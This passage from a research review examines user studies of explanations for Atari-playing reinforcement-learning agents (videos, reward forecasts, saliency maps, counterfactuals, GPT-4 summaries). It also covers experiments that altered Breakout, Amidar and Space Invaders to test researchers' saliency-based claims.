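| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each energy pill and each blue ghost |
| Survive | +0.5 for every time step without losing a life |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for every time step alive |

They included the last goal to see whether viewers could recognise behaviour that makes no sense for a human player.

The study compared four kinds of explanation. The first was a video from the agent's training that showed what it did after a similar position. The second used words and a chart to show the reward the agent expected at each of the next 40 time steps. The third was a saliency map made with SARFA, which highlights what sets the chosen action apart from the alternatives. The fourth and simplest was a sentence stating the agent's next action.

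The forecasts use a method from *Explaining an Agent’s Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024). The method shows the expected reward at each time step instead of adding them all into one Q-value. A viewer who knows the rewards could learn a lot from these forecasts. The forecast should be about +0.5 at every step for the surviving agent, and about −0.5 until it dies for the agent trained to lose a life. The dot-eater's forecast should rise and fall with the number of dots ahead.

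The researchers took 20 game positions, five from each agent's play, and produced explanations of all four agents at every position. That made 80 questions for each kind of explanation, and five people answered each question. In three-quarters of the questions, the agent was in a position from another agent's game, which it might never have reached in its own play.

The 100 participants, recruited online in North America and the UK, each answered four questions per explanation and rated their confidence in every answer.

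### How often viewers were right

| Explanation | Correct answers | People with at least 1 of 4 right | People with 3 or 4 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 91 | 44 |
| Forecast rewards | 34.9% | 87 | 9 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 72 | 8 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 67 | 5 |
| Expected from guessing | 25% | 68 | 5 |

Only the video was clearly better than guessing for all four goals. Over all 16 questions, the most successful participant got nine right.

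Even with the video, people often confused goals that lead to similar play. They identified the agent that ate energy pills and ghosts 69.3% of the time, but the agent that ate dots only 40.5%. For the agent that ate dots, more answers named energy pills and ghosts (46) than dots (41). An agent clearing the maze of dots presumably eats energy pills too, so a clip of it can fit both goals.

With the forecasts, viewers got 140 of the 400 answers right, compared with about 100 expected from guessing. Most of the extra 40, about 25, were for one goal, "lose a life", which viewers recognised 50.5% of the time. Towers and colleagues point out that this was the only goal with negative rewards, so viewers could spot it by the minus signs. Accuracy on the other three goals averaged about 30%, which is hard to distinguish from guessing.

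The sentence about the next action also seemed to help people identify one goal, "survive", which they got right 46.5% of the time. But people who read these sentences often chose "survive" regardless of the agent. They picked it in 144 of 400 answers, including about a third of those about other agents. Towers and colleagues suspect that people would rather believe an agent was trying to survive or eat dots than to lose lives. This doesn't fully fit the data, because people chose "lose a life" 86 times and "eat energy pills and ghosts" only 59 times. A single move, such as turning left, fits several goals about equally well, so viewers have to rely mostly on their priors.

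With saliency maps, viewers' most common answer was wrong for every goal. They most often mistook both the dot-eating agent and the surviving agent for the one that ate energy pills and ghosts. They most often mistook the pill-and-ghost eater for the surviving agent, and the agent trained to lose a life for the dot-eater. Towers and colleagues conclude that people consistently misread the maps because the parts of the screen they consider important for a goal differ from those the network treats as important.

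The study shows that viewers couldn't identify the goal from these maps, but it gives only weak evidence that the maps steered them towards particular wrong answers. The most popular answer was wrong for all four goals, but this would happen about a third of the time if everyone guessed (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32). The most striking result is that 37 of 100 answers named "eat dots" for the agent trained to lose a life. If everyone guessed, at least one of the 12 wrong answers would get a count that high in about 6% of such studies. Overall accuracy was 22.5%, which isn't reliably below the 25% expected from guessing.

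### Confident answers

The next table combines the published counts for the five confidence levels into two groups.

| Explanation | Answers rated confident or very confident | Correct among these | Correct among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 271 of 400 | 56.8% | 45.7% |
| Forecast rewards | 180 of 400 | 36.7% | 33.6% |
| Next action in words | 220 of 400 | 27.7% | 30.0% |
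| SARFA saliency map | 188 of 400 | 23.9% | 21.7% |

Viewers' confidence predicted their accuracy only with the video. Accuracy rose from 31% for unconfident answers to 49% for neutral, 56% for confident and 60% for very confident ones. Four of the five very unconfident answers were right, but five answers are too few to draw a conclusion from.

With the other explanations, viewers' confidence was a poor predictor of whether they were right. Viewers were confident or very confident in nearly half of their answers with saliency explanations, yet those answers were no more accurate than guesses. These viewers were overconfident, even though overconfidence is hard to measure on this scale because a rating of "confident" doesn't imply a particular success rate.

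Among people who read the agent's next action, confidence was probably unrelated to accuracy. Towers and colleagues report that accuracy fell as confidence rose, but that pattern depends on the two ends of the scale, where 5 of 9 very unconfident answers and 10 of 48 very confident ones were right. Accuracy was 29% to 30% at the three levels in between.

Ratings of the explanations were also a poor guide to accuracy. When asked how well each explanation had helped them understand the agent's goal, people gave the video an average of 3.56 out of 5 and the next-action sentence 3.50, although accuracy with the sentence was 24 percentage points lower. The forecasts got the lowest ratings for understanding, ease and confidence, even though people using them had the second-highest accuracy.

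Some of the low accuracy may be due to carelessness. The survey tested people's comprehension at the start but had no attention checks later, and the median participant finished in 14 minutes. People who spent longer tended to get more answers right, with a correlation of 0.325. Towers and colleagues call this weak, but among 100 people a correlation of that size would rarely arise by chance. Several participants also said the explanations or the task confused them.

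### The missing comparison with ordinary footage

The most successful explanation was footage of the agent playing. This shows that a relevant clip conveys a goal better than a saliency map, a reward forecast or a statement of the next move. But no group watched plain, full-length games, so the results don't show whether any explanation improves on simply watching the agent.

A group without explanations could have done better than 53%. The researchers chose goals that should lead to visibly different play, and viewers might need only one game to identify the goal of an agent that keeps running into ghosts. But long stretches of a full game fit several goals, so a well-chosen clip might be more useful. Mark Towers had himself co-written the proposal that advised researchers to include such a group.

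The agents' imperfect play is another complication. Each agent trained for 10 million steps, and the researchers suggest that stronger algorithms and training for up to 200 million steps might remove some of the moves that looked poor for the goal.

### Altered screens that show a strategy

Viewers have done better in other studies with known rewards, although the tasks differ too much to compare scores directly. Olson and colleagues had used altered screens to reveal a blind spot, and Huber and colleagues tested whether such screens could also convey a strategy. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents. The first learned from the game's standard reward, in which blue ghosts are worth most. The second was rewarded only for eating power pills, and the third got a point for every step it survived.

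Their method, GANterfactual-RL, works like software that turns a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra. They recorded each agent's play and sorted the screens by the action the agent chose, so that all the "left" screens formed one group and all the "up" screens another. A network G then learned to redraw a screen from one group as if it belonged to another. In simplified notation, it learned by reducing three penalties:

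L = L_real + λ₁·L_action + λ₂·‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖

L_real is high if the picture doesn't look like a real game screen. L_action is high if the picture doesn't resemble the screens on which the agent takes the new action a′. The last term measures how much the original screen s differs from the result of redrawing it for a′ and then redrawing that for the original action a. This discourages unnecessary changes. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ were 1 and 10.

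A second network estimated L_action by learning to predict the agent's choices, so training didn't guarantee that the agent itself would make the new move. In tests, each agent made the new move on between 46% and 59% of the Ms. Pac-Man screens, compared with 20% to 28% with Olson and colleagues' method.

The researchers recruited three groups of 30 people for the user study. Everyone saw five moments per agent, along with the agent's move in each. The moments were chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which picks varied moments where the choice of move matters most. Two groups could also drag a slider to turn each screen into an altered version.

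Participants then chose, from a list of six, up to two objects that they thought mattered most to the agent's strategy. They got a point if they chose the object the agent's reward favoured, either alone or with Pac-Man. They got no point if they paired it with any other object.

| What the group saw | People after exclusions | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original screens only | 30 | 0.80 |
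| Altered screens from Olson and colleagues' method | 28 | 1.18 |
| Altered screens from GANterfactual-RL | 23 | 1.65 |

Someone who picked at random from the 21 possible selections would score about 0.29. If there were no ties, the reported effect size of 0.477 would mean that a person who saw GANterfactual-RL screens outscored a person who saw only the original screens in about 74% of pairs. Huber and colleagues had expected the older method's altered screens to mislead people because so few of them worked, but the group that saw them also scored higher than the group that saw no altered screens.

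The benefit may be smaller than these scores suggest. The researchers excluded people who never looked at the altered screens, a rule that couldn't apply to the group shown only the original screens. This removed seven people from the GANterfactual-RL group and none from the original-screens group, so the remaining GANterfactual-RL participants may have been more careful. The groups that scored higher also picked Pac-Man more often. That choice carried no penalty and used one of the two picks, which left fewer chances to make a mistake.

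Understanding the strategies better didn't help people choose which agent would earn more points or survive longer. The researchers note that people often assume surviving longer brings a higher score. But the ghost-avoiding agent survived about nine times as long as the agent with the standard reward and scored less than half as much.

People who saw only the original screens understood the agents least but were the most satisfied. After the strategy task, they rated their satisfaction 3.77 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.20 for people who saw the older method's pictures. Some participants complained about visual flaws in the altered screens.

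### Which reward the agent puts first

For each pair of rewards, Septon and colleagues asked participants which one the agent prioritised, or whether it was indifferent between them. With three possible answers, guessing would be right a third of the time.

The two studies used Ms. Pac-Man and a driving game called Highway, in which a car can earn points for changing lanes, speeding up and keeping to the right-most lane. Four Highway agents had different rewards. "Fast and Furious", for example, earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping to the right-most lane. After exclusions, 127 people took part in the Highway study and 159 in the Ms. Pac-Man study.

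The researchers compared four groups in each game. Participants saw moments chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS or at random, shown either as videos or as still images with reward bars, which split the agent's expected reward by type.

The groups with reward bars were significantly more accurate in both games. Huber and colleagues later put the score with reward bars in this study at 60% of the maximum. HIGHLIGHTS improved on random moments only in Ms. Pac-Man, and only when there were no bars. Combining it with reward bars gave no overall advantage over the bars alone, though it may have helped with some close comparisons:

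| Correct answer | Random clips | HIGHLIGHTS clips | Random moments with bars | HIGHLIGHTS moments with bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fast and Furious" puts speeding up before changing lanes | 18% | 26% | 44% | 55% |
| The ghost-eating agent puts blue ghosts before ordinary pills | 12% | 30% | 20% | 31% |

In the ghost comparison, every group did worse than guessing. The agent's Q-values for ghosts and pills were close, so "indifferent" would have been a reasonable answer, but it counted as wrong.

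Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward bars suited this task unusually well. Participants could often answer by looking for the tallest bar. In Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers had also consulted the agents' Q-values, which the bars display, when they wrote the answer key. The Highway result is better evidence because the rewards themselves determined the order of priorities there.

The groups with bars also saw still images instead of videos, so the study can't completely separate the effect of the bars from that of the format. But a still image alone seems unlikely to reveal more about an agent's priorities than a video of the same moment.

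### Showing the move the agent didn't make

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) returns to the Highway game with COViz, a display that shows viewers what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. COViz forces the agent to take its second-best action and then lets it drive as usual for seven steps. A red rectangle marks where the car would have been, next to the car's actual path. Viewers see outcomes from the game itself rather than a picture generated by a neural network.

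The scenes came from moments where the two futures differed most in value:

I(s) = |V(actual state after 7 steps) − V(alternative state after 7 steps)|

V is the agent's estimate of its future reward. The researchers first tried choosing moments by the usual gap between Q-values, but at those moments the agent tended to steer straight back to its original path, so the two videos looked almost the same.

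Participants judged which of two rewards each of three agents prioritized. In the first study, 115 people were split into four groups, and each group saw one kind of display. In the second, 49 people saw COViz for one agent, reward bars for another, and a combination of the two for the third. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| Display | Correct, study 1 | Confidence, study 1 | Correct, study 2 | Confidence, study 2 |
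|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips only | 31% | Not given | Not tested | Not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 4.04 | 40% | 3.93 |
| Reward bars | 45% | 3.80 | 48% | 4.02 |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 4.03 | 63% | 3.83 |

Amitai and colleagues describe the single displays as better than random. This is true if there were three possible answers, as in the study by Septon and colleagues, but not if there were two.

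The combination was significantly better than either display alone in both studies. In the second study, participants always saw it last, so practice might have helped them, but the first study used separate groups and gave almost the same result. A more serious problem is that the combined display showed bars for both the chosen action and the alternative, while the bars-only display showed them just for the chosen action. Some of the gain may come from comparing two sets of bars rather than from the video.

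Of the 49 participants who saw all three displays, 28 ranked COViz first and 26 ranked the combination last, even though the combination helped people most. One participant called it too confusing. In the first study, the group that saw only clips was the least accurate but gave the highest satisfaction rating, 5.4 out of 7. The differences in satisfaction weren't significant.

### Whether the studies agree about confidence

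Two earlier papers, GANterfactual-RL and the work by Septon and colleagues, don't support most of what Towers and colleagues claim about them. Towers and colleagues write that in those two studies and their own, "users consistently demonstrate poor objective performance despite high subjective confidence", and that self-reports have little or no correlation with accuracy. This would be a strong result if all three studies supported it, because they used different explanations and tasks.

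Huber and colleagues measured satisfaction but didn't report confidence ratings. People gave better answers with the altered screens but were less satisfied. This supports the claim that self-reports can differ from performance, but it can't show that people were overconfident.

Septon and colleagues did ask participants how confident they were, and average ratings were above the middle of the scale. Reward bars significantly improved accuracy without a matching rise in confidence or satisfaction. But this is a comparison between groups, and they don't report whether a person's confident answers were more often right than their unconfident ones, which is what Towers and colleagues measured. Poor performance is also an odd summary of the study, since the bars improved people's answers.

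Towers and colleagues also describe the task differently from the original paper. They say participants chose the better of two agents, whereas Septon and colleagues had participants compare two rewards for a single agent.

The COViz studies, which the claim doesn't mention, fit it better. People who saw only COViz got roughly 40% of the comparisons right, but their average confidence was about 4 out of 5, similar to that of people who got over 60% right. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found something similar outside games. Participants' accuracy on a difficult task rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw an AI's answer. Adding an explanation didn't improve their accuracy further (48.8%), though their confidence rose over the course of the experiment.

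In the studies so far, average confidence and satisfaction have been poor ways to choose between explanations. How well an individual viewer's confidence predicts their accuracy seems to depend on the material. Viewers of Towers and colleagues' videos had some sense of when they were right, but viewers of the saliency maps had almost none. This may be because people spend their lives judging purposes from movement but have no practice at judging them from heat maps.

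### Newer studies and explanations written by language models

Recent work has mostly tested other kinds of understanding. In the *ReShap* (2026) user study, participants work out an Atari agent's next action from a simplified version of its policy and rate how much they trust clips of its play. Neither task requires them to know the agent's goal.

*Grounding Insight* (2026) reanalyzes the 816 written answers that Hilpert and colleagues collected from people watching agents learn. It reports that observers often mistook exploration for randomness or the lack of a goal. They also misjudged which sub-goals came first, as in the answer "Avoiding furniture is clearly a primary goal". Because the answers had already been collected, the analysis can't show whether an explanation would have corrected these mistakes.

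Language models can describe an agent's behaviour, but their descriptions may be based on the goal that seems most natural. Zhang, Guo and colleagues tested this in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), using a search-and-rescue game in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. "Rescue" agents dealt with rubble and victims as soon as they found them, and "search" agents explored every room first.

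The researchers had GPT-4 explain moves that fitted both strategies. They gave it the current situation, either alone or with a list of rules describing the agent's behavior or a sample of the agent's past moves. The rules came from a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no checks, trained to imitate the agent. An expert then judged whether each explanation named the right strategy. Each figure is based on 20 explanations.

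| Information given to GPT-4 | Right about "rescue" agents | Right about "search" agents |
|---|---|---|
| Rules from the decision tree | 90% | 90% |
| A sample of past moves | 60% | 0% |
| Current situation only | 70% | 0% |

When it wasn't given the rules, GPT-4 tended to assume that an agent in a rescue game was trying to rescue people. A viewer might well assume the same. If they then relied on GPT-4's explanation, it would seem to confirm their guess, even though it rested on the same assumption.

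In the accompanying user study, 29 people predicted an agent's next move, read an explanation and predicted again. With the rule-based explanations, the odds of a correct prediction were about 4 times as high as with no explanation and about 14 times as high as with explanations based on past moves. These ratios suggest that people did worse with explanations based on past moves than with none, though Zhang and colleagues don't report a test of that comparison. The rule-based explanations did about as well as ones written by a human expert.

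Participants rated explanations based on past moves about as helpful as rule-based ones, so their preferences didn't show the same difference. They also couldn't reliably spot false statements in either kind. In interviews, some said they noticed that an explanation didn't match the agent's strategy but liked it as much or more, because it could have been true of a different agent.

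## What happened when researchers' saliency claims were tested by changing the game

Researchers who interpret their own agents know the reward function and can inspect the network, but they too can accept an explanation because it is plausible. They watch the footage, look at the saliency maps and settle on an explanation that would make sense for a human player. They can't find out whether it is right unless someone changes the game.

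### Luring opponents and digging tunnels

Greydanus and colleagues trained an agent to play Pong, a simple tennis game, against an opponent that follows a fixed program. The agent won more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent couldn't return. After watching the footage, the researchers thought the agent had learned to lure the opponent towards the bottom of the screen and then aim for the top.

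Greydanus and colleagues changed their minds when they saw the saliency maps, which barely highlighted the approaching ball. Once the kill shot was on its way, the maps highlighted only the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked against this one predictable opponent.

The new account makes the agent look less capable, but the researchers hadn't tested it any more than the old one. The two accounts are compatible, since a fixed series of moves could include one that draws the opponent downwards. Greydanus and colleagues wrote that they could not have gained this insight just by observing behaviour. They might have gained it by observing the agent against a different opponent, and other researchers later altered Pong to find out.

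The most famous interpretation of an Atari agent is that it learned to tunnel through the wall in Breakout. If a player clears a whole column of bricks, the ball can pass through the gap and bounce between the ceiling and the top of the wall, knocking out many bricks in a few seconds. In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind speculated that a strong agent was learning this strategy. *Graying the black box* (2016) describes a Breakout agent that carves a tunnel on the left of the screen and then keeps the ball above the bricks for as long as possible.

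Greydanus and colleagues reported that their agent entered and left a "tunneling mode" within a single frame. The critic's saliency map was nearly blank at one moment, but twenty frames later it highlighted the far left of the wall and kept doing so for the next 70 frames.

An agent that tends to send the ball to the left will also end up with a tunnel on the left, whether or not it represents tunnels. Ordinary play can't separate the two possibilities, as with dots that always lie along the walls of a maze.

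### Forty-six claims and three checks

Atrey and colleagues wanted to know how often researchers check such interpretations. They searched 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of saliency map, and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 of those papers.

| | Jacobian maps | Perturbation maps | Object maps | Attention maps | All maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims found | 21 | 11 | 5 | 9 | 46 |
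| Claims that explain the behaviour | 19 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 40 |
| Claims with further evidence | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

In all 46 claims, researchers took the highlighted area to be what the agent was focusing on. In 40 of them, they also inferred what the agent had learned or why it acted as it did. Only three claims came with any further experimental evidence.

For one of the three, Christian Rupprecht and colleagues had generated pictures of the states in which a Seaquest agent would most value each action. The submarine's oxygen was low in many of the pictures, even those for actions other than going up. The researchers suspected that the agent hadn't learned to surface for air, so they ran it several times and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

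In the other two checks, Raghuram Annasamy and Katia Sycara altered the scene. They placed an extra pellet beside a route their Ms. Pac-Man agent had followed in training, and the agent went past without eating it. They also turned the triangular formation of aliens in Space Invaders upside down. The agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them.

The 7% figure describes the habits of a few research groups rather than the whole field. Of the 46 claims Atrey and colleagues listed, 17 come from a single paper by Zhao Yang and colleagues, and another eight come from Greydanus and colleagues. One of Yang's examples is from Enduro, where the player has to overtake a set number of cars each day. Yang and colleagues wrote that "the agent celebrates in advance" to explain why a saliency map shifted from the cars to the counter when 13 cars were left.

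Atrey and colleagues object most strongly to claims that no observation could refute. Their example is the claim that a Seaquest agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy and was shooting at it. A researcher could count how often the agent shoots at divers, but the count wouldn't show that the agent had misunderstood anything.

The interpretations can also be subjective. The survey quotes a paper by Dmitry Nikulin and colleagues on two versions of a Breakout agent. They suggested that one version sees shooting through the tunnel as a good strategy, and speculated that the other has no high-level concept of a tunnel and strikes wherever it has already broken through. Either description might fit both agents.

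### A template for claims that can fail

To make such claims testable, Atrey and colleagues recommend writing them in a standard form:

{concept set X} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

For the tunnel claim, X is the bricks, R is the ability to identify a partly finished tunnel, and B is moving the paddle to hit the ball towards it. If the area around the tunnel is bright because the agent recognises tunnels, the brightness should follow the tunnel when someone moves it. The network no longer learns after training, so new learning can't explain a change in the map.

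The kind of change matters as well. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds by what they alter:

| Kind of change | Pixels | State of the game | Concept in the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changed | Same | Same | Adding noise that a person wouldn't notice |
| Semantics-preserving | Changed | Changed | Same | Mirroring a symmetrical board |
| Fat-hand | Changed | Changed | Changed | Moving the player's character somewhere else |

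Most saliency methods rely on distortion, such as blurring the ball, which leaves the game itself unchanged. A semantics-preserving change instead produces a different, valid position in which the concept still applies. In research on causal models, "fat-hand" describes an experimenter who means to change one thing but accidentally changes others too, like someone with thick fingers on a small keypad.

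Whether a change preserves the concept in a claim depends on the claim. Sliding the wall of bricks sideways leaves the tunnel intact, so it preserves the concept in a claim about recognising tunnels. But it also changes the tunnel's distance from the ball and paddle, which would matter for a claim about how the agent aims from a particular spot.

The usual Atari software makes it hard to change a game's state, because it runs the original games and hides most of their internal variables. Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) therefore rewrote Atari games from scratch in *ToyBox*. A researcher can pause one of their games, export its state, move a brick or an enemy, and let the agent play on. *Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) describes a version with three games: Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders.

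These are imitations, because the original source code isn't available. To check them, Tosch and colleagues trained ten agents with each of three algorithms on both versions of each game. The algorithms ranked in roughly the same order and scored similarly on both versions of Breakout and Amidar. The scores for Space Invaders weren't comparable because the imitation has only the first level.

### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

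Atrey and colleagues trained their agents with A2C, which produces an actor and a critic like those of Greydanus and colleagues. They used the same network design for Breakout and Amidar, and made Jacobian, perturbation and object saliency maps of the altered states.

They started from a Breakout position where the saliency map was bright around a tunnel, then mirrored the wall from left to right. The brightness didn't reappear in the same way around the mirrored tunnel. The tunnel's new position relative to the ball might have caused this, so they mirrored the ball and paddle as well. To a person, this is the same position seen in a mirror, but the pattern still didn't carry over.

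Atrey and colleagues also slid the wall sideways. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they repeated the test with the ball and paddle on the far left. Again, the saliency map didn't simply follow the tunnel. They concluded that saliency depended heavily on location, but they report no statistical test for this experiment.

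This counts against inferring that the agent recognises tunnels because the tunnel is bright on the saliency map. It doesn't show that the agent never aims at a tunnel, because the researchers measured the map and not where the agent hit the ball. The agent could have learned to aim at a tunnel in one part of the wall, where it had dug many during training, without recognising tunnels elsewhere. As *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, saliency maps explain a decision from the current state alone and ignore the agent's plan and current goal. If the agent digs tunnels deliberately, that is a plan, so a saliency map would leave it out.

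Foley and colleagues had already tested the behaviour directly. They used two agents trained with PPO, another common method, one for 10 million steps and the other for 50 million. For each brick in the wall, they removed all the others in its column, so that one more hit would complete a tunnel. They then ran 30 trials, each with one life and the equivalent of four minutes of play. An agent that looks for tunnels should complete the tunnel quickly, whichever column it is in.

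The median time to hit the last brick ranged from 17 to 400 steps, depending on the brick. Each agent sent the ball to the same places whatever the wall looked like. The agent with less training favoured the right side, and the other favoured the central column. Foley and colleagues called the idea that agents eagerly open tunnels "completely unsupported".

The same two agents coped well when the ball started at angles they might never have met in training, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain their trouble with the changed game. The longer-trained agent did have an odd weakness with near-vertical shots. It would sometimes bounce the ball straight up and down off the middle of its paddle repeatedly without making progress, whereas a person would soon get bored and try something else.

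Calling the tunnel claim in general "completely unsupported" is still too strong. The test checks whether an agent can finish a tunnel anywhere on the board, so an agent that deliberately digs in one favourite column would fail. The evidence fits a preference for a place better than a general concept of a tunnel. Separately trained agents favoured the left, the right or the centre, and each seems to have had one preferred spot. Whether that habit counts as "digging a tunnel" depends on how much a viewer means by the phrase.

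None of these experiments used the agents that inspired the claim. Mnih and colleagues trained theirs with a different algorithm, and the agent that Greydanus and colleagues described had a memory, which the later agents lacked. Atrey and colleagues say their choice of agent was arbitrary because they wanted to demonstrate a method. They also warn that repeated changes to a game would work poorly with an agent that remembers earlier frames.

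### Tampering with the score in Amidar

In Amidar, the player has to travel every passage of a board while avoiding enemies. Atrey and colleagues noticed that the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency maps as the player's character. This is strange because a human player doesn't need to look at the score to decide where to go.

They thought the agent might have learned to associate a rising score with reward. Another possibility was that it used the score to look up its next move. Amidar is deterministic, so the same moves always lead to the same situation, and an agent that follows a fixed route could use the score to tell how far along it was. The researchers tested the claim that the agent uses the score as a guide by tampering with the display in four ways:

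| Manipulation | What the display showed |
|---|---|
| Intermittent reset | Back to 0 every 5 to 20 time steps |
| Random | A new number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 time steps |
| Fixed | One number from 0 to 200 for the whole game |
| Decreasing | 3,000 at first, then 1 to 20 less at every time step |

Atrey and colleagues averaged the results of 50 runs over the first 1,000 time steps. The agent collected less reward than in the normal game under all four manipulations, usually because it died early. The size of the loss varied, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. They then compared the change in reward with the change in saliency, and found correlations between 0.041 and 0.274 for the object maps. Even the highest correlation accounts for less than 8% of the variation. They conclude that saliency doesn't determine behaviour, since similar maps can accompany very different play.

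The paper's text reports that all but one of these correlations were statistically insignificant, but the table in its appendix lists three of the four as significant, with only the fixed score insignificant. This discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion, because the correlations are weak either way. The p-values are also hard to trust because they appear to treat 1,000 consecutive time steps as independent observations, although what happens at one step largely determines what happens at the next.

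How the researchers handled deaths may also have affected the correlations. When an agent died, they carried its last reward forward and set saliency to zero for the remaining steps. Early deaths therefore lowered both reward and saliency, which could create some correlation on its own.

This experiment supports saliency maps more than its conclusion suggests. The maps showed that the network was sensitive to the score display, and changing the display did change how well the agent played. A viewer who saw the score highlighted and inferred that the agent's play depended on it would have been right. The maps couldn't show how the agent's play depended on the score, or which false scores would hurt it most.

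The saliency also wouldn't necessarily change. If an agent uses the score to choose its moves, the score display still influences those moves when the numbers are false, so it should stay bright. The result is compatible with the claim that the agent uses the score as a guide, but doesn't prove it. The agent would never have seen a score counting down from 3,000 in training, and might have played badly just because the screen looked unfamiliar.

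### Moving the enemies in Amidar

Atrey and colleagues also had the impression that enemies grew brighter on the maps as they approached the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify and avoid nearby enemies. The researchers first measured the distance and saliency of five enemies in 1,000 frames of ordinary play. Then they moved salient enemies closer or farther away and measured the saliency again.

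The table gives the correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency. A negative number means the enemy was brighter when nearer, and an asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05.

| Enemy | Object map, ordinary play | Object map, enemy moved | Perturbation map, ordinary play | Perturbation map, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204* | −0.126* |
| 2 | −0.298 as printed | 0.039 | −0.191* | 0.132 |
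| 3 | 0.119* | −0.022 | −0.283* | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275* | −0.028 | −0.320* | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217* | 0.032 |

The figure of −0.298 for the second enemy is probably a misprint for −0.0298. The paper gives it a p-value of 0.35, which is impossible for −0.298 with 1,000 frames but fits −0.0298.

With the object maps, only two enemies showed a significant correlation between brightness and distance in ordinary play. The fourth enemy was brighter when near, and the third was brighter when far away. Both correlations disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies themselves. This is good evidence that distance wasn't what made the fourth enemy brighter. The evidence is weaker for the third because, judging by the published figures, the researchers altered only about 110 to 160 frames for each enemy except the first. A sample of that size would usually miss a correlation as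 weak as 0.119.

The perturbation maps tell a different story. Atrey and colleagues write that they found no correlation with these maps either, but their own table shows that all five enemies were significantly brighter when nearer in ordinary play. The visual impression that led to the hypothesis was correct for these maps, though distance accounts for only 4% to 10% of the variation in saliency. (The p-values again treat successive frames as independent.)

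Moving the enemies had a significant effect on the perturbation maps for only one enemy, and that effect was small. So distance was probably not the main reason enemies looked brighter when near the player in ordinary play. Enemies start far away and close in as the game goes on, so anything else that makes them brighter later in the game could explain the pattern.

The Jacobian maps can't confirm or refute the claim. For the moved enemies, the table lists a slope, correlation and p-value of exactly zero in every row. A correlation of zero can't have a p-value of zero, so either the saliency never varied or the calculation failed.

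Like the Breakout experiment, this one measured the saliency maps and not the agent's moves. It undermines the inference that the agent identifies nearby enemies, but the agent might still avoid them. For example, it could track all enemies, near or far, and plan a route around them, in which case an enemy's distance would make little difference to the map.

Tosch and colleagues directly tested whether their agent avoided enemies. In the version of Amidar that the agent trained on, enemies follow fixed loops stored in a table. Moving such an enemy has no lasting effect because it jumps to the next position in the table. The researchers therefore gave the enemies new rules. In one version the enemies turned at random, in another they moved along the board in a regular pattern, and in a third they chased the player on sight. The researchers also started some games with the enemies close to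 the player.

The agent survived these ambushes surprisingly well at first because it used the jump button, which lets the player pass enemies a limited number of times. When the researchers disabled jumping and started the enemies nearby, the player died quickly unless the enemies followed the familiar table. Tosch and colleagues take this as a sign that agents may have memorised enemies' paths rather than learned to avoid them.

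This is stronger evidence against evasion than the saliency results, but the detailed results come from a single agent. The researchers also did not establish whether the agent jumped because enemies were close or out of habit at the start of a game. If it was reacting to enemies, jumping was a kind of evasion, and disabling the jump button removed the only kind it had learned.

A similar test in Space Invaders involved the shields that the player can hide behind. Greydanus and colleagues had noticed that their maps often highlighted the area above the ship, and suggested that attending to this area might help the agent tell whether it was protected. When Tosch and colleagues removed two of the three shields, their own agent didn't spend more time near the remaining one. It kept to its usual positions even with no shields. Their version of the game was easy enough that random moves could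 score fairly well, so the agent may have had little reason to learn to hide.

### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Atrey and colleagues still recommend saliency maps as an "exploratory tool", a way to find hypotheses that other evidence then has to support. In their Amidar experiment, for example, the map prompted them to test whether the agent's play depended on the score display, an idea that probably would not have occurred to anyone watching the footage. Annasamy and Sycara likewise added an extra pellet after their visualisations suggested that the agent was memorising positions.

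Saliency maps are also useful when researchers already have a suspicion, as with the hint pixels that Greydanus and colleagues planted in Breakout. But Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) note in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that this was the only case where Greydanus and colleagues could verify their maps, because they had added the pixels themselves.

Later papers sometimes overstate the findings of Atrey and colleagues. Maier and colleagues write that the tests showed popular explanations of Atari agents "do not hold up", but there were only three tests, and one did not refute its hypothesis. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* says that only 7% of claims were "experimentally verified", but the survey counted claims that came with further evidence, which is a weaker standard.

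Even so, *Attention Trajectories* is the most constructive reply to the criticism. Charlotte Beylier and colleagues add up the saliency on each kind of object across a fixed set of 50 frames, rather than interpreting a few striking ones. They then compare the totals between agents and change the game to see whether the totals predict what happens.

They trained ten Breakout agents with each of four algorithms. By the end of training, about 60% of the saliency fell on the bricks in agents trained with DQN or QR-DQN, two algorithms that learn Q-values. For agents trained with A2C or PPO, it was about 20%. If these totals mean anything, changing the colour of the bricks should hurt the first two groups more. The researchers measured the effect as a relative change in score:

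Δr = (r_changed − r_normal) / r_normal

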